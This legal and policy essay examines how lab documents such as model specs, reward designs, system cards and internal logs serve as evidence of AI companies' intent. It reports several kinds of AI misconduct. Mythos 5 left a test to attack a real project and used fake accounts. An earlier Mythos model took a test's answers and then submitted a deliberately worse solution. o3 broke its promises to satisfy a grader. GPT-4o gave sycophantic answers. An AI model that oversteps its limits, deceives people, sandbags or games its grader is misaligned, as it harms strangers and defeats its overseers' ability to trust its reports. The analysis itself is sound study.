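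According to the Raines, OpenAI changed the rules to maximise engagement, but none of the passages they quote gives that reason. A company might tell its chatbot to stay in a conversation because it wants to hold the user's attention, or because it thinks a flat refusal would leave a distressed person alone. Drafts and comments on the 2024 text could help show which reason OpenAI had. The Raines also point out that OpenAI kept automatic refusals for copyrighted material. The company did treat the two subjects differently, but refusing to print song lyrics is unlikely to hurt the person who asked for them.

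Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and the Raines link the increase to the new rules. One person's use can't establish that link. The link also depends on when OpenAI first gave users a model trained on the February revision, which may not have happened before April.

### The GPT-4o launch and OpenAI's answer

The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If these allegations are true, they are good evidence of haste and perhaps recklessness, but not of a wish to make users dependent. The Raines also quote an admission that testing was "squeezed", but it came from the team that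 evaluates catastrophic risks, so it is weaker evidence about self-harm testing.

Some of the Raines' best evidence about the model itself comes from a later system card. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts, but only 73.5% on one that used longer conversations. The second test may also have had harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. To prove what OpenAI knew before Adam died, the Raines would need an earlier result.

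The same problem affects an admission that OpenAI published on the day they sued. It wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This proves that OpenAI knew by August 2025, and dated test reports could show whether it already knew in April.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had got around its safeguards, its terms required users under 18 to have parental consent, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines say the instruction never to quit the conversation undercut any such advice. Both accounts of the chats could be true. The logs can show how often ChatGPT recommended help and what it wrote next, but not why OpenAI trained it that way.

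The Raines asked for a jury trial, and others have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of the claims resemble the states' earlier ones against Meta. The suits share lawyers and large identical passages, so they are closer to one reading of the evidence than to eight independent readings.

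### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a bot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

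Meta could not easily disown the document as one employee's opinion, because the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It is also hard to fully accept the explanation that the passages were a mistake. The standards gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable ways to describe a child, so somebody had thought about what to allow.

But Meta noted in the document that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. The standards are therefore strong evidence of what Meta was willing to tolerate and what it told the people training its models to allow, but weak evidence that it set out to build bots that would flirt with children.

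Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like Meta's standards some of the best available documentation of how to expect such systems to behave. An expert could check whether a bot behaves that way, because some of the rules are unusually specific. For example, the bot may answer a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. A model is unlikely to do that without being trained or told to, so a bot that did it repeatedly would be good evidence that Meta had used the standards in its training or instructions. An ordinary refusal would prove little, because the standards don't require the fish picture.

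Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them, according to The Decoder (2025). In a US court, the rule on later safety fixes would limit how a claimant could use that change as evidence.

### When a company's leaders warn of danger

In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

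An executive who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and keeps building it is acting in spite of the risk, not because of it, to use the distinction from *Feeney*. The warning is therefore not evidence that the company wants the catastrophe. Whether it shows that the company knew of a danger depends on how specific it is. "Our tests found that this model deceives its operator to finish a task" would be strong evidence of what the company knew about its product. "AI could destroy humanity" is an opinion about future systems, many of which other companies may build. The speaker may sincerely believe it, but may also want to impress investors or persuade legislators to regulate competitors.

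A warning can even help the lab that gave it. If a customer claims that the lab hid a risk, the lab can point out that its chief executive had talked about that risk for years. This defense works only if the warning covered the problem that hurt the customer.

The groups' claims are still allegations. To prove them, the groups may not need to show purpose, because California's unfair competition law generally doesn't require intent. The warnings could help them show that the danger is serious and that the companies can't call it unforeseeable.

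Warnings in securities filings call for more caution. A public company must describe the main risks to its business, and its lawyers have good reason to list them broadly because investors may sue over an omission. A warning that "our models may behave in unexpected ways" is therefore weak evidence that anyone had seen a model do so. It becomes more significant if internal tests show that a model had already behaved that way. The company's description of how it makes money is often more useful. If a lab told investors that its revenue depended on how long people chatted, that would be evidence that it had a motive to prolong conversations, but not that it had trained the model to do so.

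### How a thumbs-up made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

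An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor plan for a tea-towel business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.925 to 0.825. If the two signals count equally and the stated purpose stays the same, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3, and training makes similar answers more likely.

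OpenAI's account of its launch review is better evidence of its priorities than the Model Spec. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. This is some evidence of carelessness, but not of a plan to flatter people.

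OpenAI's next decision supports that view. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The homeware shop's owners, by contrast, kept their recommender after learning about the returns. But OpenAI wrote this account itself and called it an early assessment, so a claimant would want to see the reward weights and the testers' notes.

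Claimants have used one of OpenAI's admissions too broadly. The Raines quote its statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update in the original post, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the update came out, so the admission doesn't describe the version he used. The Raines could make better use of OpenAI's later remark that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes the same admission, but its value there depends partly on whether Lines was using ChatGPT during the few days the update was live.

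### Does a model follow its developer or its grader?

Reinforcement learning creates a further problem with relying on a lab's stated aims. An automated **grader** scores the model's answers during training, and the model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward instead of what the developers want. As long as the two match, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it learned.

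Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They invented a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while its leadership demands honesty. They also invented the reverse.
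2. They had a language model write thousands of documents set in each world, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what each side wanted, but not how AI models behaved.
3. They trained one copy of o3 on each set of documents, so that it would treat that world as real.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared the results.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

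| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards task completion | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. So did tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the results changed much less during training.

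The 87% figure matters most for a court because that copy of o3 had also learned that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. A lawyer searching this fictional company's files would have found a clear policy against broken promises, yet the model broke its promise. Evidence about what the grader rewarded would have predicted the model's behaviour much better.

The experiment doesn't show that released models behave like this. The researchers studied versions of a model from a single training run, none of which had received safety training, and mostly gave them short programming tasks. The added documents may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers did not test the Model Spec against the grader, and they acknowledge that it might have a stronger influence.

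The results also make good scores in system cards weaker evidence. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty could pass the lab's tests and behave differently elsewhere. Reports of bad behaviour are more convincing because a lab has little reason to invent them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card reporting that an earlier Mythos model obtained a test's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

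### Claude Mythos 5 and a stranger's software

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

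AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten runs, according to figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

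In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it trains Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with. Mythos 5 plainly broke that rule when it created false identities to pressure a stranger, and Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The constitution is good evidence against a claim that Anthropic wanted such an attack, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict what Mythos 5 would do in this test. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that its training methods are imperfect.

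Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, and had not told them to stay off the internet. AISI said its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", The Record reported. A court trying to decide whether anyone intended the attack would have AISI's instruction to find the data and Anthropic's constitution as evidence, but neither organisation had asked for an attack on a stranger.

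A line such as "this is only a test" in a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why the model acted, and a court shouldn't accept it as an excuse or a confession without further tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

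A company's search of its own records also needs checking. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Finding no others in this second search is much stronger evidence than it would have been in the first.

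### The evidence to add to each document

| Document | What it can prove about a trained model | What a claimant should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | How the lab wanted its models to behave on that date | Training records showing whether and how the lab used it for the version in dispute |
| Guidelines for raters | Which answers the lab told people to prefer or let pass | A sample of the ratings they gave |
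| Reward design | What the lab rewarded during training | A comparison of models trained with and without the disputed signal |
| System card | How one version behaved in the lab's tests | Tests under the conditions in which people used it |
| Safety framework | What the lab undertook to check | Records of whether it did so before launch |
| Launch review | What the lab knew and accepted at release | The underlying test results, and what the lab did about later complaints |
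| Executive's statement or securities filing | What the company wanted outsiders to believe, and sometimes what it knew | An internal record that links the statement to a particular model |

Comparing training methods would give the most direct evidence of what caused a behaviour, but that evidence is also the hardest to get. Few courts would order a lab to retrain a frontier model, so a claimant may have to rely on smaller experiments the lab ran while choosing its reward signals.

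For the Raines, the main question is whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep distressed users talking. They would need the raters' guidelines and reward weights for the version Adam used, and an expert would need to test that version in long conversations. If longer conversations earned a higher reward, the Raines would have a specified objective that matches the purpose they allege, and messages about why OpenAI chose it could complete their case. If the reward ignored length but the model still kept people talking, that would be learned behaviour, and the Raines would have to show when OpenAI noticed it and why it left the model in use.

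## What a lab should record, and the legal risk of recording it

The Raines can obtain OpenAI's reward weights and raters' guidelines only if the company wrote them down and kept them. A lab decides what to record long before anyone sues, usually for engineering reasons such as repeating a training run or finding the change that broke something. Its notes may be enough for an engineer who remembers the meeting, but a judge reading them five years later will need more.

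### A record that a later reader could test

A lab should write its records for somebody who wasn't at the meeting and doesn't trust the lab. Each of these seven steps gives that reader something to check:

1. State the intended use before training begins, in terms that could turn out to be false. Nobody can test "help people". A reader can compare "answer adults' factual questions, and do not act as a companion" with the training data and with later conversations.
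2. Write down the specified objective: every reward signal, what it measures, its weight and the reason for including it. Save the training settings and the raters' guidelines as well, since a summary can be wrong.
3. List the options the team seriously considered and say why it rejected them. If the team turned down a safer option, its reason may be the best evidence of what it wanted.
4. Choose the measures that will decide the launch, with pass marks, before running the tests. Then record the results, including any failure the lab decided to overlook. None of the tests OpenAI required before its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, and a dated list would let an outsider see that kind of gap.
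5. Describe each known failure: how often it happens, under what conditions, and who learned of it on what date.
6. Log every change with its date, model version, owner and approver, and quote any objection in the objector's own words. Correct a mistake by adding a new entry, never by overwriting the old one.
7. Keep a register that ties every public claim, whether in an advertisement, a system card or an executive's speech, to a test of a particular version. When the version changes, repeat the test or withdraw the claim. With such a register, Workado's marketing staff would have had to find the test behind "98%" before using it.

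The lab also has to keep the models themselves. If it deletes an old version, an expert can read the team's measurements but can't repeat them. Legal advice belongs in a separate file, so that the lab can hand over the log without an argument about privilege.

### An invented entry

Suppose a lab trains a chatbot with one reward signal for accuracy and another for user approval, which is measured by thumbs-up ratings. Accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval 0.10. The product team thinks the answers sound cold and proposes raising the approval weight to 0.25. The lab trains versions with three approval weights and gives each to 50,000 users for two weeks. It also asks each version 2,000 factual questions in which the user first suggests a wrong answer.

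| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Raise the weight of user approval from 0.10 (version 4.2) to 0.15 (version 4.3) |
| Reason | Users complain that answers are curt. We want warmer answers, not longer conversations |
| Prediction, 2 March | Approval will rise, and accuracy will fall by no more than 2 points |
| Result at 0.10 | 61% of ratings positive; 12.0 messages per user a day; 1,760 questions right (88%) |
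| Result at 0.15 | 66% positive; 12.6 messages (up 5%); 1,740 right (87%) |
| Result at 0.25 | 70% positive; 13.2 messages (up 10%); 1,660 right (83%) |
| Objection, 16 March | Evaluation lead: "At 0.25 it agrees with people who are wrong. We haven't tested long conversations, where I expect this to be worse at any weight." |
| Decision, 20 March | Reject 0.25 because of the lost accuracy. Release 0.15. Test long conversations by 20 April, and return to 0.10 if accuracy there is below 80% |
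| Owner and approval | Proposed by the head of the reward team; approved by the heads of product and safety |

An expert could check most of this by testing the saved versions on the 2,000 questions and counting the messages in the logs. She might caution that the fall at 0.15 may not be real, because two equally accurate models would often differ by one point on that many questions by chance. A five-point fall is almost certainly real.

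The entry is also evidence of purpose. The lab's rejection of the version that raised usage by 10% is better evidence than the line saying that nobody wants longer conversations, which is easy to write and proves little. But the lab knew on 20 March that its choice would probably raise usage by 5%, and that nobody had tested long conversations. If it then skipped the April test, the entry would help to prove carelessness. If a manager cancelled the test and wrote "usage is up, leave it alone", a court could reasonably conclude that the lab now wanted the extra usage, even if it had not wanted it in March.

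The change also affects the register. If the lab claims on its website that the chatbot gets 88% of these questions right, that figure applies to version 4.2, and the lab should change it to 87% on the day it releases version 4.3.

### What laws and agreements require

Governments already require parts of such a record, though no single law covers all of it.

| Source of the duty | What the lab must produce | From when |
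|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is "designed to optimise for" | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Fuller documentation, including the intended purpose, later changes, and dated and signed test reports | December 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys |
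| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that includes its intended uses | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors by 31 December 2026; standards for controls in January 2027 |

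The EU's rules come closest to the seven steps, because they require documentation of what a model is "designed to optimise for", which is nearly the definition of its specified objective. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine labs that break them. A lab gives this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request but does not have to publish it, so an injured user may never see it.

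SB 53 mainly regulates what labs tell the public. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a lab's frontier models. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a register tying claims to tests would be a natural way to prove that. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a false claim that a chatbot never flatters its users would fall outside SB 53, although ordinary consumer law might cover it.

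The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, would have made labs record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York's maximum penalties are higher than California's, at $3 million for a repeated violation.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline.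 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January, so the companies may hire auditors before settling the standards for the controls. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

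If a long conversation with version 4.3 harmed a user, her lawyers would probably quote the objection of 16 March on the first page of the complaint, because it shows that one of the lab's own experts predicted the problem four days before the lab approved the release. If the lab had kept no written records, the lawyers would have much less to quote, but the lab would also have no proof that it rejected the version people used most. A nervous company may think only about the risk from the objection.

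Metcalf and colleagues compare this incentive to the history of tobacco companies, which knew about the health risks, concealed what they knew and paid for skewed research. They add that ignorance is not always a defence, since a company can be strictly liable for harm it didn't know about. Ignorance helps a company most where a claimant must prove knowledge or purpose.

In 2025 six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of deliberately avoiding knowledge of harm to its users. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied the safety of Meta's virtual-reality headsets, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, alleged that Meta responded to former employee Frances Haugen's 2021 leak of Facebook's research on teenagers by having lawyers review sensitive studies at every stage. He wrote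 that Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it thought the answers too risky to know, and demanded that he erase evidence that children in Germany had faced sexual demands in virtual reality.

Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, alleged that a lawyer scrutinised all her work and that she was instructed not to investigate the harms children were experiencing. She told senators that she wished she could say what percentage of children were affected, but that Meta had not allowed her to do the research.

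Meta denied the allegations, saying that its lawyers never edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak. He wrote that the disputed interview was with a mother who had agreed to it, and that the researchers had gathered nothing that identified her child.

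The number of studies doesn't settle the argument, because the researchers' complaint is about what could be asked and reported in them. A court could resolve the dispute about deletion by establishing who consented and what the recording contained, but no court has done so. Sattizahn and Savage are good witnesses to what Meta's lawyers instructed them to do, but weaker witnesses to the lawyers' reasons, unless the lawyers explained them.

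### Four documents and the lawyers' advice

Four internal Meta documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, provide some evidence of the lawyers' reasons. When the researchers wrote them, families and school districts were already suing Meta over teenagers' mental health. Meta later gave the documents to the District of Columbia in a consumer protection lawsuit, then demanded them back as privileged.

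Judge Yvonne Williams examined the documents privately and described them in her October 2025 ruling, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those passages. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerns a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers had seen.

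Williams applied the exception to privilege for crime, fraud and similar misconduct, and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but stressed in a footnote that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

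Two California courts considered the same documents and disagreed with her. A Los Angeles judge, quoted in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), held that lawyers may advise confidentially on the direction and wording of research as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In the federal case, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang relied on Meta's confirmation that it still had the earlier versions of the documents. He ordered Meta to produce them so that the plaintiffs could compare the text before and after the advice (Berman, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). Kang warned that his ruling would lose its basis if those versions did not exist.

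In July 2026 the District's highest court left Williams's order in place because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it set aside, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. That test is demanding, so the decision only weakly supports her reasoning.

The jury in the states' federal trial saw what appears to be the fourth document on 25 August 2026. It was a chat among Instagram employees while lawyers edited the employees' slides (MLex, 2026). The lawyers had changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. They had also removed figures showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the rate of adults. One employee guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail". Another message quoted a lawyer who wanted to avoid "litigation exposure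 risk" for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive.

The guess about a paper trail is weak evidence, but the lawyer's instruction is much stronger because it gives the reason for the edit. Mosseri testified that he hadn't known about any of this and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, said the team had put the removed data on later slides and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers. The final deck would show whether he was right about the data.

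The California courts seem right that nobody has destroyed a document if every version survives. But if a lawyer removes a figure from the only version of a presentation an executive will read, the executive may never learn it, even though the court still has the evidence. That could change the outcome of a case that depends on what senior people knew.

### The argument for keeping research private

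On the same day, a senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, he had seen during a famous leak how such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

The analyst has a point. A newspaper can easily quote the 26% figure from Meta's "Groomers" test without the comparison readers need to interpret it, and a company that studies its product closely may look worse than a rival that doesn't. But people are more likely to misread a leaked slide than a full study published with its methods. The analyst's argument also doesn't justify Meta keeping findings from its own executives or telling the public something its research contradicts.

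The legal risk would not justify refusing to do the research either. In October 2026, newly unredacted court papers described Meta rebuffing employees' efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Refusing to do a study removes the risk that someone will misquote it, but also means that nobody can be warned by its findings.

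### Careful wording, copied lawyers and short retention

Companies that expect lawsuits often train employees to write more carefully, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defends as ordinary legal advice. Lawyers tell staff to label opinions as opinions, and not to write "this is negligence" when they mean that something went wrong. This can improve the evidence, since an engineer's opinion on the law of negligence is worth little. TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim* reports allegations that Meta went further and suggested describing findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal".

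A lab can tell the two kinds of edit apart by checking whether the edit keeps every measurement and prediction. If the evaluation lead had written "this will be worse", a lawyer could reasonably ask her to change it to "I expect this to be worse". Deleting her sentence about long conversations would fail the test because it would remove a warning. Replacing "worried" with "care deeply" would also fail, because the reader could no longer tell whether parents were unhappy.

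Another habit is to copy a lawyer into a message in the hope of making it privileged, even if nobody wants legal advice. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the states' federal trial, refused to protect instructions from "a lawyer with a business hat on". During the trial she overruled Kang and released the redacted parts of the 2023 chat because she thought the lawyers had been giving business advice.

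In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The hats may have been a joke, and they can't show whether any particular document is privileged.

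Overusing privilege can also hurt the company. If the invented lab withholds its log entry as legal advice, it generally can't show the jury that entry to prove it rejected the 0.25 version.

The simplest of these habits is deleting messages after a short time. A company may delete old messages to save money or protect privacy, but once it can foresee a lawsuit, it risks sanctions for deleting them. Automatic deletion removes innocent explanations along with damaging remarks, so it is a poor policy for a lab that believes it behaved well. A lab could delete routine chat on a fixed schedule but keep its decision log, test results and model versions for much longer. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years.

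### Protections for honest records

One proposed remedy is a privilege for **self-critical analysis**, which would keep a company's candid review of its own failures out of evidence. A federal judge recognised a similar privilege for hospitals in 1970, in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other's work frankly if patients' lawyers could read the minutes. Federal courts have mostly refused to extend it to other businesses. But in 1996 Congress gave lenders a privilege for certain tests of whether they discriminate, such as sending in people who pretend to want a loan. The privilege holds only if the lender acts to correct likely violations and does not use the results in its own defence.

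The argument for such a privilege is strong if nobody would run the test without it. But a company's review of itself is often the best evidence of what it knew, and a broad privilege might have hidden Meta's 2022 presentation on problematic use among teenagers. A privilege for AI labs should therefore be narrower than the lenders'. If the lab fixed the problem, the privilege might protect a frank discussion of what went wrong, but not the measurements. The invented lab would still have to disclose that accuracy fell to 83% at the higher weight.

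Rule 407, the federal rule on later safety fixes, already gives some protection. If version 4.3 harmed a user in May, the lab could return to a weight of 0.10 in June with less risk that the change would be used against it in court. Without the rule, its lawyers might advise it to leave the weight unchanged until the user's case was over.

But the rule covers only changes made after the injury. A business customer harmed in July while still running version 4.3 could use the June change as evidence that the lab knew about the problem. Courts have also generally admitted the investigation that led to a repair, even when they excluded the repair itself. The rule therefore encourages a lab to fix its model but gives it little reason to write down why.

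A **safe harbour** would protect a company that met a set standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, or that substantially follows a federal framework for managing AI risks. This makes good records an asset. But a company could complete all the required records without learning anything from them, or legislators could set the standard before anyone knows which tests matter. A standard written in 2024 might well have omitted sycophancy. California's more flexible rules on automated hiring let a court judge the quality of an employer's tests. They give companies less certainty but are harder to satisfy with paperwork.

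### Outside pressure to keep records

If every lab must document its reward signals, honest labs are no longer at a disadvantage, because other labs can't avoid producing awkward evidence by keeping no records. Metcalf and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that such rules change companies' incentives to learn about harm even if companies follow them imperfectly.

Companies would still decide how much effort to put into records required by law. In an internal document shown at the Oakland trial, Meta employees wrote of regulators' demands, "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Fogu, the listed lead author, testified that he couldn't remember writing it. A law that requires a section called "reasons for the change" can't easily make people write candidly in it. Legislators should put more weight on items that are harder to fake, such as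 saved model versions, dated results and predictions written before the tests.

Outside auditors could make those items more reliable. If an auditor receives a copy of the log every month, the lab gains little by rewriting it later. An auditor with access to old versions can also repeat the tests. But the lab usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may see only what the lab provides. The Meta settlement is a good model for the White House accord in giving its auditor broad access, but not in keeping the auditor's reports confidential. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the public needs enough access to challenge the regulator as well as the developer.

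**Whistleblower protection** helps bring out facts that were never recorded, such as a manager's order to cancel a study. SB 53 prohibits labs from punishing employees who manage the most serious safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A whistleblower may remember selectively or hold a grudge, but a regulator can check the account by demanding the lab's records.

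Leaks to the press can also make a company more secretive. Sattizahn and Savage both say that Meta tightened its control over research after Haugen's disclosures. If they are right, the leak made later findings harder to produce. That is a reason to make reporting to a regulator safer, but not a reason to punish people who leak.

SB 53 would not have protected Savage, because the harms she wanted to study were not catastrophic under its definition. An employee whose lab cancelled her study of flattery would be in a similar position. California's general whistleblower law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, but a lab that decides not to run a study may not be breaking any law.
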